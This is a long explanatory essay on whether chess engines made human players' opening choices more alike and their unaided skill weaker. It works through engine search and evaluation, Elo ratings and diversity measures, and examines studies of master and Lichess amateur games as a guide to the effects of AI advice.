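# Did chess engines make human players more alike and less skilled, and what does that predict for AI advice?

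## Chess engines and the two claims about them

A chess engine is a program that evaluates chess positions and recommends moves. Shops have sold chess-playing machines since the late 1970s, and the best engines have played better than any human since the 2000s. Chess players have therefore been learning from a machine that is better than they are for longer than anyone else, and people wondering how AI advice will affect medicine, law or writing often look to chess for a precedent. In *When machines take over* (2025), the sociologist Fabian Anicker treats professional chess as a "model case" for the effects of superhuman AI on society.

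Two worries recur in that discussion. One is that players who all consult the same engine come to make the same choices. The other is that they lose, or never gain, the ability to play well without it. To judge either claim, readers need to know a little about how chess games begin, what an engine computes and when players may use one.

### Openings and preparation

In chess, two players, White and Black, take turns moving, and a player wins by attacking the opponent's king so that it cannot escape capture. Many games end in a draw. The opening is the first phase of the game, and much of it follows sequences of moves that players have named and studied. White has 20 possible first moves. If White moves the pawn in front of the king forward two squares, and Black replies by moving the pawn in front of the queen's-side bishop forward two, the game is a Sicilian Defence. A few specific moves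 can then lead to the Najdorf, one of the Sicilian's many branches. A player's repertoire is the set of openings they use.

Players built up this knowledge over centuries, mostly by trial and error, and they memorize much of it. Before a serious game, they also study the positions they expect to reach against that opponent, nowadays with an engine. Yoni Wilkenfeld writes in *Can Chess Survive Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2019 essay in The New Atlantis, that grandmasters (holders of the highest title in chess) may arrive with the first fifteen moves or more already worked out.

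### What an engine computes

An engine combines a search through possible continuations with an evaluation, which gives a number to each position where the search stops, positive if White stands better and negative if Black does. The documentation of Stockfish, a free engine and one of the strongest, explains the basic procedure, called minimax. Suppose White has two candidate moves. After the first, one of Black's replies leads to a position worth +3.0 and the other to a position worth −1.0. After the second, the replies lead to +0.5 and +0.2. A competent Black will choose −1.0 in the first case and +0.2 in the second, so the engine recommends White's second move, even though the first could lead to +3.0.

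The engine then repeats the search, going one half-move (one move by one side) deeper each time, for as long as the user lets it run. With 30 legal moves in every position, looking ten half-moves ahead means examining about 590 trillion positions, which would take nearly two years at ten million positions a second. Engines get around this by pruning (dropping unpromising branches) and by searching forcing moves, such as checks, more deeply than the rest. At great depth, Stockfish 15.1 follows only about 1.5 moves per half-move on average. At that rate, a search to depth 50 covers about 640 million positions, which takes about a minute at the same speed. Because it skips so many moves, the engine sometimes misses a short forced checkmate that a cruder, exhaustive search would find. Its advice is a very good estimate, and nobody has solved chess by proving the best move from the starting position.

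Chess engines evaluate positions in pawns or centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). An evaluation of +1.0 used to mean an advantage of roughly one pawn. Stockfish's developers have since tied the scale to results, so +1.0 now means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent, and 0.0 means an almost certain draw. Researchers grade human moves by centipawn loss, which is how much worse the evaluation is after the move played than after the best move. If the best move keeps White at +0.40 and White's move leads to −0.10, the centipawn loss is 50. Because the scale has changed between versions, centipawn losses from studies that used different engines can't be compared directly.

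### How far ahead the machines are

Chess measures strength with Elo ratings, numbers computed from results that predict how a player will score against another rated player. A win counts one point and a draw half a point. If player A has rating Ra and player B has rating Rb, A's expected score per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

Players with equal ratings can each expect to score 50% of the available points. According to Nicholas Carlini's *Could a modern chess engine on a Pentium have defeated Kasparov* (2026), a 200-point rating lead raises the expected score to about 75%, a 400-point lead to about 90%, and a 1,000-point lead to about 99.7%.

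Tom Stafford notes in *Superhuman intelligence already exists* that the highest rating any human has reached is 2,882, by the Norwegian Magnus Carlsen. Stafford puts the best engines above 3,600, and Carlini puts Stockfish near 3,700. Carlsen's peak is 759 points below an engine rated 3,641. Since 10^(759/400) is about 79, his expected score per game, E, is about 1/(1 + 79), or 1/80. That is about 12 points in 1,000 games, which he could get from 24 draws and no wins.

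That figure is only a rough guide, because humans and engines are rated in separate pools of opponents, and the two sets of ratings have no common zero. To place Stockfish on the human scale, a person would have to get at least a few draws and wins against it, which the Stockfish team now considers almost impossible.

### From home computers to neural networks

For the first decade or so, strong players had little to learn from chess computers. Fidelity Electronics released the home chess computer Chess Challenger 10 in 1978, and by 1982 programs on small computers could beat most amateurs, according to Google Arts & Culture's *How AI is Shaping the Chess World*. They were still no match for professionals. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Garry Kasparov (2010) describes playing 32 chess computers at once in Hamburg in 1985, the year he first won the world title, and winning every game.

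The first computer aid that mattered to professionals was a database of past games rather than an engine. In 1987 Kasparov used an early version of this database, ChessBase, to prepare for a simultaneous match against eight German opponents, and won 7–1 after two days of study. Engines took longer to become useful. The New Atlantis essay quotes Kasparov's recollection that the engines of the early 1990s were already dangerous opponents, but their chess was "ugly and inhuman" and of little use for serious training.

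The victory of IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue over Kasparov, by 3.5–2.5 in May 1997, is the best-known event in this history, but perhaps the least important for how people learned chess. Deep Blue had 480 purpose-built chess chips and examined about 200 million positions a second. IBM closed the project soon afterwards, so it never became a tool for study. Daily practice changed when ordinary computers reached comparable strength. Carlini puts the best engines that ran on a 1996 desktop at a rating of roughly 2,300, some 500 points below Kasparov. The gap closed within a few years. The program Rebel 10 beat Viswanathan Anand, the world's second-ranked player, in 1998, and in 2003 Kasparov could only tie two matches against commercial programs running on servers that anyone could buy. *Kasparov on Human and Machine Chess* (Juul, 2010) quotes Kasparov as writing that contests between humans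 and machines held little interest before 1994, when the machines were too weak, or after 2004, when they were too strong. By 2010 a $50 program for a home PC could easily beat most grandmasters.

Up to this point, engines relied on human chess knowledge. Grandmasters explained to programmers what a rook or a weak pawn was worth, and the programmers wrote those judgements into the evaluation by hand. Anicker describes the result as an incomplete copy of human understanding combined with enormous calculating power. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, a descendant of its Go program AlphaGo, which started with only the rules and learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself. It beat Stockfish in a 100-game match with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, while searching about a thousandth as many positions. Volunteers built an open program on the same principle, Leela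 Chess Zero, which appeared in 2018 and which grandmasters now use widely for preparation. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, its developers added a small neural network in August 2020 as an alternative to the handwritten formula. The network was trained on evaluations of millions of positions and immediately improved the engine by more than 80 Elo points. Stockfish 12, the first official release with the network, typically won at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost against its predecessor.

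These stages matter for any before-and-after comparison because the advice changed in kind as well as in strength, so a player who trusted an engine in 2005 learned somewhat different chess from one who trusted an engine in 2020. In *The big Dvoretsky interview, part 3*, which Peter Doggers conducted in November 2010, the trainer Mark Dvoretsky complained that computers underrated positional sacrifices, in which a player gives up material for a lasting but hard-to-calculate advantage. He suspected that strong young players had learned to underrate them too. Seven years later, AlphaZero drew admiration for making such sacrifices.

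### Help in study, none in play

Players may study with an engine as much as they like but may not consult one during a game. The International Chess Federation's Laws of Chess for games at a physical board, which took effect in January 2023, forbid players to use notes, advice or any other source of information during play (FIDE, 2022, Article 11). Players also need the arbiter's approval to carry an electronic device. A player found with an unapproved device loses the game, unless the event has set a milder penalty, and the arbiter may have players' clothes and bags searched.

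This rule makes chess useful as evidence. When a doctor or programmer works with an AI system, the finished work reflects both of them, and an observer cannot easily tell what the person could have done alone. Tournament chess players train with engines for years and then compete without them, in public, with every move on record, so their games show what they can do unaided. There are exceptions outside ordinary competition, such as the "advanced chess" that Kasparov promoted, in which both sides may consult computers throughout the game.

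The separation is incomplete in two ways. Some players cheat, and nobody knows how many. More subtly, players can memorize an engine's moves before a game. Team Liquid's *Computers changed chess* recounts a game from the world championship match between Vladimir Kramnik and Péter Lékó. Both teams had used computers beforehand to examine the position that arose at move 25. Kramnik's team stopped the engine too early and thought the position was fine. Lékó's team let it run longer and found that Black was winning. Lékó, playing Black, won the game. This difference in computer analysis helped settle the result even though no computer was in the room during play.

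"Unaided" play in chess means play without an engine present, but the player may still remember much of what an engine recommended. Opening moves test memory and preparation as much as judgement. Moves clearly show what a player can do alone only once the game goes beyond the player's preparation.

### The two claims and their opposites

Homogenization is a fall in the variety of choices across a population of players, and its opposite is a rise in that variety. Deskilling is a fall in unaided skill that comes from relying on the machine, whether experienced players lose skill or learners never acquire it. Its opposite is people playing better on their own because they studied with engines.

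Neither claim implies the other. Imagine a club of 100 members who each play a single opening, with ten members playing each of ten openings. They all buy the same engine, and a year later every member rotates through the same three openings and makes fewer mistakes. The club has homogenized, from ten openings to three, while its members have become more skilful. Homogenization has to be a claim about the population, because each member's own repertoire has grown from one opening to three. In a second club, the ten openings stay as popular as they were, but the members have got used to switching on the engine before they think and now miss three-move combinations they once found, so they have lost skill without the club losing variety.

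Much of the popular argument blurs the distinction between the two claims. Wilkenfeld grants that computers have added to understanding but maintains that they "have helped to flatten chess", making it less creative, mysterious and dynamic. In Wilkenfeld's account, engines showed that many playable-looking positions were lost, which left fewer positions in which both sides could believe in their chances. This is close to a homogenization claim, but draws are weak evidence for it. All twelve regular games of the 2018 world championship match were drawn, but Wilkenfeld also cites an analysis by the data scientist Randy Olsen, who found that draws had become more common since 1850, long before engines, and slightly less common since about 1990. Draw rates also don't measure how similar games are, since drawn games can follow different openings.

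In 2010, Kasparov argued that players who train with engines become almost as free of dogma as the engines, judging a move by whether it works rather than by tradition. That should widen the range of moves they consider. But Kasparov also said that "humans today are starting to play more like computers", and imitating one adviser should narrow that range. A more recent TechSpot report suggests more variety, because players who grew up with engines now deliberately choose slightly inferior openings that their opponents know less well.

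Dvoretsky explained how engines could make players less skilled. An engine shows short tactics (forced sequences of a few moves that win material or give mate) as soon as they appear on the board, so a student who analyses with the engine on never practises finding them. In a real game, the student has to find them at almost every move. Dvoretsky thought students or trainers could avoid this damage if they replaced the lost practice with deliberate exercises. Grandmasters describe a similar effect. In *Wetware*, Luke McShane (2022) admits that "when Stockfish is running, my brain goes to sleep", and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, then sixth in the world, told The New Atlantis that a player used to looking at computer lines will not be mentally engaged when it is time to play.

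Optimists point to the overall standard of play. In *Our Deep Blue Moment* (Persuasion, 2023), the journalist Francisco Toro argues that today's best players are far stronger than those of a generation ago because they use insights that only a superhuman machine could have given them. Toro expects lawyers, doctors and engineers to improve in the same way. In a reply, *Our Deep Blue Obsolescence* (Persuasion), Sam Kahn concedes that the level has risen but objects that the fun has gone, now that a phone settles in seconds what club players used to argue over after a game. Kahn's complaint is about what the game is worth to its players, and it could be fair even if both variety and skill had grown.

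Toro and Dvoretsky disagree less than they seem to. Players can become stronger overall, by learning better openings and correcting their errors faster, while one ability is weaker than it would have been with different training. A rise in average strength doesn't rule this out. It also doesn't show that engines caused the improvement, because each generation also learns from what earlier players discovered.

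## Have chess openings become less varied?

Chess openings have not become less varied at White's first move. Masters spread their games over more first moves today than in 1850, and each move's share of games has hardly changed since engines became strong. A move or two later, the evidence is thinner and there are some signs of narrowing. The evidence for amateurs comes mostly from one large study, whose causal claim is weaker than it first appears. The question is also hard to answer because "variety" has several meanings, and a population of players can lose one kind while gaining another.

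### What counts as variety

Variety within one repertoire is the spread of a single player's choices, so someone who plays the same defence against every opponent has none. Variety across players can mean how many openings the whole population uses and how evenly, or how much players' habits differ from one another. Change over time can mean that the amount of variety rises or falls, or that openings go in and out of fashion while the amount stays the same.

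Researchers mostly use two formulas. Let pᵢ be the share of games that begin with opening i. Shannon entropy, a measure from information theory, is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

and its unit is the bit. If everyone plays the same opening, H is zero. If two openings split the games evenly it is one bit, and with four it is two bits. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) applied the formula to the first twenty half-moves of chess under altered rules, where an entropy of zero would mean that each side had only one playable sequence of moves. The other formula gives the chance that two games drawn at random have different openings:

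D = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

Here pᵢ² is the chance that both games use opening i, so the sum is the chance that they match.

Entropy (H) and D usually move together, but they can move in opposite directions. Suppose three openings take 40%, 40% and 20% of the games in one year, and some years later one opening takes 55% and three others take 15% each. H rises from 1.52 to 1.71 bits, while D falls slightly, from 0.64 to 0.63. H gives more weight to the less popular openings, and there are now more of them. D depends mostly on the favourites, and one favourite now accounts for over half the games.

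Neither formula shows whether players differ from one another when a researcher applies it to the whole population at once. If three players play equal numbers of games, and one always plays the Sicilian, another the French Defence and the third the Caro–Kann, each opening has a third of the games and the population's entropy is 1.58 bits. If all three players later use all three openings equally often, the entropy is still 1.58 bits, even though each player's repertoire has widened and nobody could tell the players apart by their openings.

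When everyone plays the same number of games, the population's entropy exactly equals the average entropy within players plus a term for the differences between them. In the example, the average within players rises from 0 to 1.58 while the term for differences falls from 1.58 to 0, so the total stays the same. Nearly all studies of chess openings report either the total or the part within players, so they could miss this kind of convergence.

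The result also depends on how finely a researcher divides the openings. The standard reference work, the *Encyclopaedia of Chess Openings*, sorts them into 500 codes, according to *Quantifying the complexity and similarity of chess openings* (2022). ChessBase (2014) reported 4,000 distinct openings in 650,000 tournament games since 1850, with 30 of them making up 70% of the games. Other researchers count only the first move or two, which misses the variety among players who all choose the Sicilian but diverge at move ten.

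### Masters since 1850

Few people have studied this question directly. Oulkeroglou (2024) did so in an empirical thesis at the Rotterdam School of Management, *Chess as a Model for Strategic Adaptation to AI*. Most of the evidence on masters comes from people charting the history of openings for its own sake.

The longest series, in *How chess openings rose and fell, 1850 to 2026* (Olson 2026), covers 1.2 million tournament games. In the 1860s, 93% of games began with 1.e4, which moves the king's pawn two squares. By the 1940s that share had dropped to about 42%, and 1.d4, the equivalent move of the queen's pawn, was about as common. The shares have been fairly stable since the 1970s, at about 43% for 1.e4, about 37% for 1.d4, and 11% and 7% for two quieter moves, 1.Nf3 and 1.c4. Calculated from these shares, D for the first move rose from about 0.13 in the 1860s to about 0.66 today.

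Nearly all of that increase came before anyone could study with a computer. The shares of the main moves changed by 30 percentage points in the first hundred years, and by less than 10 in the engine era. *Large-scale Analysis of Chess Games with Chess Engines* (2016), a separate analysis, also found more fluctuation in first moves between 1900 and 1960 than between 1960 and 2015, when the shares tended to stabilize. These figures show no clear sign that engines made masters' first moves more or less alike.

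Players could also have imitated AlphaZero's network without losing any variety in their first moves. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) compared the first moves of people with those of AlphaZero. The entropy of human first moves, a measure of their variety, has risen over five centuries, while AlphaZero's fell as it trained. Its network began by giving all 20 first moves the same probability, which is 4.32 bits of entropy, and after a million training steps the figure was between 2.76 and 3.02 bits in three runs. Part of that remaining variety comes from random noise that the developers added to the training games, but Olson's current shares for human masters work out at only about 1.8 bits.

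In *The complex evolution of chess openings*, Hurtado (2026) used the complete games of the Chess Olympiads, the international team championships, from 1924 to 2024. Hurtado measured the entropy of the pairs formed by White's first move and Black's reply, of which 400 are possible. It grew over the century, which Hurtado attributes to broader exploration and a taste for rare strategies. However, many more countries send teams now than in the 1920s, so a wider field of players may explain some of the growth.

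Olson's figures for Black's replies to 1.e4 suggest instead that variety has fallen in recent decades. The mirror-image reply, 1...e5, fell from about 85% of these games in the 1860s to barely 20% in the 1990s, and has since risen to almost 40%. The Sicilian has stayed between roughly 40% and 50% since the 1960s. The combined share of all other defences must therefore have shrunk from about 35% in the 1990s to about 15%. If the Sicilian's share was 45% at both dates, and three or four other defences divided the rest evenly, D fell from about 0.72 to about 0.63.

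That narrowing is real, and Olson connects it with engines, which made solid lines such as the Berlin and the Petroff respectable again. But Kramnik also used the Berlin to take Kasparov's world title in 2000, which would have attracted imitators whatever the engines' evaluation. The size of the change also depends on the starting date. In the 1860s, two random games that opened with 1.e4 would have had the same reply more than 70% of the time. Masters' openings today are far more varied than in the nineteenth century, but somewhat less varied than a generation ago. A century-long rise in variety like the one Hurtado found is therefore compatible with a dip in the last thirty years.

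Olson describes constant change beyond the third or fourth move, with particular lines of the Sicilian or the Queen's Gambit coming into fashion and going out again. This is evidence of turnover, but Olson does not calculate whether variety at that depth has risen or fallen.

This series includes every recorded game before 1970 but, from then on, only games in which both players were rated at least 2,400. The shares begin to fluctuate less at about the same date, so some of that stability may reflect a more select group of players. *Large-scale Analysis* points out that people before the 1950s tended to record only the interesting games, so the earlier fluctuations may be exaggerated.

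None of these long series separates the effect of engines from that of databases and the internet. Online play, live broadcasts, databases and strong desktop engines all spread during the same years, and each gave players a quicker way to find out what others were playing and how to respond. A change in openings between 1990 and 2020 combines the effects of all of them with those of whatever else happened to chess in that period.

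Isolating the effect of engines requires a date when engines changed and little else did. The best candidate is September 2020, when the much stronger Stockfish 12 came out. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (Ben-Moshe and Genesove, 2026) used that date to study 3.9 million classical tournament games from 2015 to 2023, and found that draws rose from about 24% to about 28% of games. The data included results and ratings, but not moves, and therefore not openings, or who used an engine. The release also came in the middle of the pandemic, when many tournaments had stopped. A similar study could look at openings, but it would still be hard to separate the effect of engines from that of the pandemic.

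### What masters copy from each other

Engines could make players more alike even if only a few leading players consult them, as long as the rest copy those players. In *Cultural transmission of move choice in chess*, Lappo, Rosenberg and Feldman (2023) studied this kind of copying in 3.45 million games played from 1971 to 2019 by players rated 2,000 or higher. They come from population biology and treat a chess move rather like a gene whose frequency changes from year to year.

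Their starting point is a model in which nobody has any preference. In a given position, each player picks a move at random from the games that reached that position the year before, so a move with 20% of last year's games should get about 20% this year. They then give each move a weight f. Its expected share next year becomes

fᵢpᵢ / Σ fⱼpⱼ

If one move has a 20% share and a weight of 1.1, and all the others have a weight of 1, its expected share rises to 21.6%. The researchers let the weight depend on how popular the move already was, how well it had scored, and what the fifty highest-rated players did with it. The dependence on popularity matters most for variety. If popular moves gain weight, players drift towards a single choice, but if popular moves lose weight, rare moves recover and variety persists.

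Lappo and colleagues fitted the full model to three positions. After 1.d4, which opened more than a million of the games, players chose Black's two main replies more often than random copying would predict when those replies were rare and less often when they were common, by up to 1.9 percentage points. This anti-conformity works against homogenization. In a Caro–Kann position, White's exchange of pawns at move three became less common because players scored badly with it. Engines also prefer another move there.

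The Najdorf variation of the Sicilian is the clearest example of engine influence. Moving the rook's pawn one square (h3) on White's sixth move spread quickly in recent years, and its growth followed its results among the top fifty players. Strong engines introduced pawn advances of this type during the 2010s. Leading players often have teams who check engine suggestions for them, and Lappo and colleagues think the move may have passed from those players to everyone else. If so, an engine's idea reached many people indirectly. The spread of h3 did not obviously reduce variety, though. It gave players another serious option where they already had several, while an older one (f4) dropped out of use.

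How much players' choices changed depended on how far into the opening they were. The mix of first moves stayed almost constant from 1971 to 2019, in line with Olson's series, and one move dominated White's second turn in the Sicilian throughout. Choices in the Najdorf position, eleven half-moves in, changed greatly. Players also seem to follow each other more closely there. Their choices after 1.d4 varied about as much as they would if players had looked at 22% of the previous year's games, compared with 45% in the Najdorf.

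Lappo and colleagues show that masters don't simply drift towards whatever is popular, but they did not calculate whether total variety went up or down. Their model doesn't include engines. They offer engines and online broadcasts as possible reasons for the patterns they found, and they point out that the model can't distinguish a player who copies a grandmaster's move from one who sees the move, checks it with an engine and likes the result.

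### Amateurs

No series of amateur games reaches back before strong engines. Online sites hold enormous numbers of amateur games, but their records begin when superhuman programs were already free. Chowdhary, Iacopini and Battiston (2022), in *Quantifying human performance in chess*, analysed 123 million games that nearly a million people played between 2013 and 2016 on Lichess, a free nonprofit chess site. They used entropy to measure how varied each player's openings were. Beginners varied their first moves more than experts, who kept to fewer main openings but met more variations within them. Among players with at least 3,000 games, opening variety fell between their first thousand games and their third thousand.

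Chowdhary and colleagues had no information on who used an engine, but they show that players specialize as they gain experience. Anyone who compares heavy and light engine users therefore has to make sure that the heavy users are not just more experienced.

Riedl and Bogert (2024), in *Who Benefits from AI?*, did observe engine use. After a game on Lichess, a player can ask Stockfish to rate each move and show better ones. The site shows whether someone requested this analysis but not who. Riedl and Bogert therefore used games between people and bots (programs that anyone can challenge for practice), where the human player almost certainly made the request. They took up to 50 games per person, for a total of 403,010 games by 52,251 players. Engine analysis was requested for 15% of the games. Only 29% of players requested it at least once, and the average across all players was 1.2 games.

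#### Did the feedback help them play better?

Riedl and Bogert ran some 70 million moves through Stockfish to score every game for accuracy on Lichess's scale from 0 to 100, where the typical score was 88. They then compared each player's later games with their earlier ones. On average, having more games analysed made no difference, but this average combined two small, opposite effects. Each analysed loss was associated with a gain of 0.05 points in later games, and each analysed win or draw with a drop of 0.05. Players also requested analysis more often when it was less useful, after 21% of the games they had not lost and only 11% of their losses.

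Even the improvement linked to analysing losses may not come from the engine. People who study their defeats are probably keener than people who don't, and keen players improve anyway. To account for this, Riedl and Bogert predicted who would request analysis, using factors that were supposed to affect requests but not skill. They then added the part of people's requests that these factors didn't explain to the learning equation, as a stand-in for motivation. With this added, the estimated effect of feedback was zero for both wins and losses.

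That correction relies on two factors, the number of games that other people analysed on the same day and whether the player had ever used the feature before. The second accounted for nearly all the predictive power. Riedl and Bogert treat it as a matter of awareness, but players discover a feature partly because they go looking for it, so prior use may well reflect the motivation that the method is meant to remove. The period is also short, since players took an average of 53 days to reach 50 games. The safest reading is that a couple of months of occasional engine feedback did not noticeably improve ordinary players.

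In a further test with 3,000 of these players, each analysed loss against a bot was associated with 0.15 points higher accuracy against human opponents, again before any correction for motivation. Each analysed game was associated with a larger gain for stronger players (0.037 points) than for weaker ones (0.021 points). Riedl and Bogert conclude that access to the engine widens the gap in skill. They also find that the feedback itself had no effect, so they attribute the wider gap to who chooses to use it and how.

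#### Did it make their openings more alike?

Riedl and Bogert classified each game by its *Encyclopaedia of Chess Openings* code, grouped players by how much feedback they had already received, and calculated how varied each group's openings were. Groups that had received more feedback tended to play less varied openings, with a correlation of −0.59.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because it is a correlation between groups that differ in more than feedback. A player must have played at least 30 games to have had 30 analysed, so players with a lot of feedback also have a lot of practice, and Chowdhary and colleagues found that practice narrows repertoires by itself. Few players use feedback heavily, and a small group will tend to show fewer openings because it contains fewer repertoires. Riedl and Bogert guard against a similar problem elsewhere by drawing samples of equal size, but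 they don't mention doing so here.

Their test of individual players is better on the first point because it adjusts for the number of bot games and for time on the site. People with more past feedback were more likely to repeat an opening from their previous five games, and the effect was larger for stronger players. But the effect was small. Multiplying someone's past feedback by about 2.7 raised the odds of a repeat by 4%. A narrower personal repertoire also does not make players more like each other. In the three-player example, the players would become less alike if each specialized more.

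Their main evidence for cause and effect comes from 42 updates to the Lichess site between late 2020 and mid-2023. Riedl and Bogert judged that 24 of these concerned the engine feedback and 18 did not. They calculated a daily index of opening variety from random samples of 100 games. They then compared the 15 days before each update with the 15 days after it, and did the same for 100 randomly chosen dates as a check. They also ran a version with 30 days on each side. The changes below are in standard deviations of the daily index.

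| Event | 15 days each side | 30 days each side |
|---|---|---|
| 24 updates related to engine feedback | −0.14 | −0.27 |
| 18 other updates | +0.19 | +0.17 |
| 100 random dates | −0.06 | −0.04 |

The changes around random dates are too small to distinguish from chance. The others are statistically significant, although the −0.14 change only just passes the usual threshold. Riedl and Bogert conclude that engine feedback causes a loss of diversity.

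The design is clever, but several steps are weak. Riedl and Bogert counted an update as related to engine feedback if its release notes contained the word "analysis". A fix to the layout of the analysis page would therefore count the same as a change that made the feedback faster or easier to find. They also report no evidence that people requested more analysis after these updates, so they have shown only that variety dipped after updates whose notes contained the word "analysis".

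Within 15 days of the other 18 updates, the index rose by more than it fell after the feedback updates. Riedl and Bogert suggest that new puzzles and training tools gave players broader skills, but a tactics puzzle seems unlikely to change which openings people choose within two weeks. If updates can shift the index this much for reasons unrelated to openings, those reasons could also account for some of the fall after the feedback updates.

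The timing of the updates makes this worse. There were 42 in about 920 days, or one every 22 days, so a window of 30 days on each side contains between two and three on average, often of both kinds. The largest estimate, −0.27, comes from the version in which the windows of neighbouring updates overlap most.

It is also unclear whose openings the index measures. Riedl and Bogert describe it as covering the entire platform, yet they left out days with fewer than 100 games, and Lichess hosts about three million games a day. The restriction makes sense only if the index comes from their own much smaller collection of games against bots. People often use those games to practise, and someone practising an opening will repeat it on purpose.

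Finally, it is unclear what the index measures. Riedl and Bogert call it "1 − Gini". The Gini coefficient is zero when all openings have equal shares of games and approaches one when a single opening has nearly all of them, so 1 − Gini rises as the shares become more even. But they also describe the index as the chance that two random games "use the same opening". That chance is the sum of the squared shares (Σp²), which falls as variety increases.

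Statisticians also attach Gini's name to D, the chance that two games differ, so one minus D is the chance that they match. If Riedl and Bogert calculated one minus D, their wording fits the formula, but the −0.14 would mean that openings became more varied. A slip in the wording is more likely, because they write "Gini coefficient" in one place and consistently treat higher values as more diverse.

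Even on that reading, evenness can stay the same while variety falls. If ten equally popular openings give way to two equally popular ones, D drops from 0.9 to 0.5. One minus the Gini coefficient stays at 1 if the calculation includes only the openings in use, but drops from 0.02 to 0.004 if it includes all 500 codes. Riedl and Bogert don't specify which calculation they used.

The paper itself raises the objection that the lost variety may have been mostly bad openings, and that players converged because they learned better ones. It replies that the reduction was concentrated among people who used the feedback. That does not settle the question, since those are also the people the engine would have taught. The finding that feedback did not improve anyone's play is a better reply, if correct, because players who had converged on better openings should have become at least slightly more accurate.

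There is some reason to suspect that engine feedback narrows amateurs' openings. The most credible evidence is the small effect on repetition within a player's repertoire. The estimates from the site updates of how much a whole population converges are too uncertain to apply to anything else.

### What players themselves believe

Many chess players think that engines have made everyone play alike. In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) surveyed 50 people, most of them at an invitational university tournament in Bologna in September 2025. The respondents included students, academics and arbiters, and the tournament field included national champions. Sixty percent of respondents agreed that heavy reliance on AI had flattened the differences in style between players.

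Even if the researchers had picked people at random, a sample of this size would leave the figure uncertain by about 14 percentage points in either direction. The wording may also have raised it, because respondents were first told that players increasingly converge on the same engine-approved moves and that this had raised concern about a loss of diversity. Frisoni and colleagues were building a chess program to counteract homogenization, so they were not neutral about the answer. A student who was 22 in 2025 has never known chess without superhuman engines, and can only compare today's play with old games and other people's memories.

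The question was about style, which covers much more than openings, including a taste for attack or risk. The same respondents also gave answers that fit poorly with the idea that players have become more alike. About 80% agreed that professional players can be recognized from their moves, and 61% thought that even a modern elite grandmaster has a dominant style. But when the survey asked them to name the style of ten current grandmasters, they reached high agreement on only four. They may believe in individual style more firmly than they can identify it, and if so, their impression that styles have become more alike is weak evidence.

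All 50 agreed that surprise and variability still matter when humans play each other. A player who believes this has a reason to pass over the engine's first choice, because the opponent has probably studied it too.

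## Why engine study narrows some choices and widens others

An engine gives everyone the same evaluation of a position if they run it for the same time, which on its own would push players towards the same moves. But engine analysis has also revived openings that players had given up, and it often rates several moves as nearly equal. It also helps opponents prepare against a player's favourite opening, which gives players a reason to vary. The balance between these effects depends on the opening and the opponent.

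### Lines that engines remove and restore

A refutation, which is an analysis showing that a line fails, takes options away from one side in one branch, but it can make the surrounding opening more popular with the other side. *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from Lékó's 2004 win over Kramnik in the Marshall Gambit, in which Black gives up a pawn to attack White's king. A longer engine search helped Lékó win by showing that Black's attack would give mate in one continuation. White players had to abandon that continuation, and the gambit became more attractive because Black had one less reply to fear.

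Analysis can also rescue a line by finding a defence that people had overlooked. Until 2020, players generally agreed that Black had to retreat a knight on move 13 in one of the most heavily played lines of the Najdorf. The Lichess article *Najdorf* describes a newer idea, 13...Nh5, which puts the knight on the edge of the board and soon gives it up for an attack on White's king. Free neural-network engines arrived at about the same time, which is consistent with an engine having found the idea but doesn't prove it.

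In a larger case, the revival of the Petroff Defence gave Black more choice but seems to have left White with less. In the Petroff, Black answers an attack on the king's pawn by attacking White's king's pawn. Olson credits engines with making the defence respectable again, and it is now solid enough that some players avoid 1.e4 because of it. In the open section of the 2026 Candidates, the eight-player tournament that selects the challenger for the world title, only about 30% of the 56 games began with 1.e4, compared with about 43% in Olson's recent figures for masters. *A Visual Recap of the 2026 Candidates Tournaments* suggests that many players wanted to avoid the Petroff. There was one Italian Game and no Ruy Lopez, the two classical ways for White to continue after 1.e4 e5.

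In the women's Candidates, by contrast, 1.e4 was by far the most popular first move, the Italian and the Ruy Lopez appeared more often, and the openings were more varied overall, even though the players had access to the same engines. Each event had only eight players, so a few specialists can change the shares substantially, but the difference makes it hard to argue that engine evaluations alone decide what people play.

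### One answer for everyone

The Najdorf also shows that sharp lines can lead to draws when both sides have studied them. White's most common sixth move in the 1960s was 6.Bg5, which develops a bishop and can lead to very sharp play. According to Lichess, top-level games with 6.Bg5 now often end in draws because both players have studied all the continuations. TechSpot reports that the sequences masters memorize often lead to positions both sides know to be level.

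The German grandmaster Jan Gustafsson calls uncritical use of the engine "hitting spacebar", after the key that plays its top move. This works while the opponent plays the expected moves. If the opponent deviates, the player may not know why the memorized moves were good.

Elite players make smaller errors in the opening than later in the game. Plysight's *Ian Nepomniachtchi's chess, by the numbers* (2026) put the average loss per move in 78 of the grandmaster's classical games at 0.05 pawns in the opening and 0.11 in the middlegame. Memorized engine moves probably explain part of the gap. Opening positions may also offer more good moves, so players lose little even without memorized moves.

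An engine can give players slightly different answers depending on how long it searches. The Dutch grandmaster Anish Giri, cited by Zahavy and colleagues, says this is why leading players use powerful cloud engines. Engine study pulls players most strongly towards one answer when the evaluation settles quickly, because a longer search then gives nobody an advantage.

### Positions with several good moves

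The same engine output can narrow one player's repertoire and widen another's. An engine ranks moves even when the top two differ by only three centipawns. A player who always picks the top move has one choice, while a player who accepts any move within ten centipawns of it may have four or five.

Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, modelled how well players can tell such moves apart. If Δ is the gap between the best and second-best move, a player finds the better one with probability

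p = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/Δ₀))

where Δ₀ measures how coarse the player's judgement is. Barthelemy set it at about 10 centipawns for experts and 100 for beginners. An expert facing a 10-centipawn gap picks the better move 73% of the time, and with no gap the choice is a coin toss. Barthelemy then added up this uncertainty over eight half-moves, for about 9,500 positions from the 2023 World Rapid Championship. For experts it was fairly high at the start of the game, fell in the middlegame and peaked in positions that the engine rated as close to equal. About 64% of all positions were within one pawn of equality.

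Barthelemy calculated these results from engine evaluations and an assumed skill level, and did not test how players chose. An equal position can also have only one move that keeps it equal. Still, the results suggest that engines leave strong players a fair amount of freedom in the opening.

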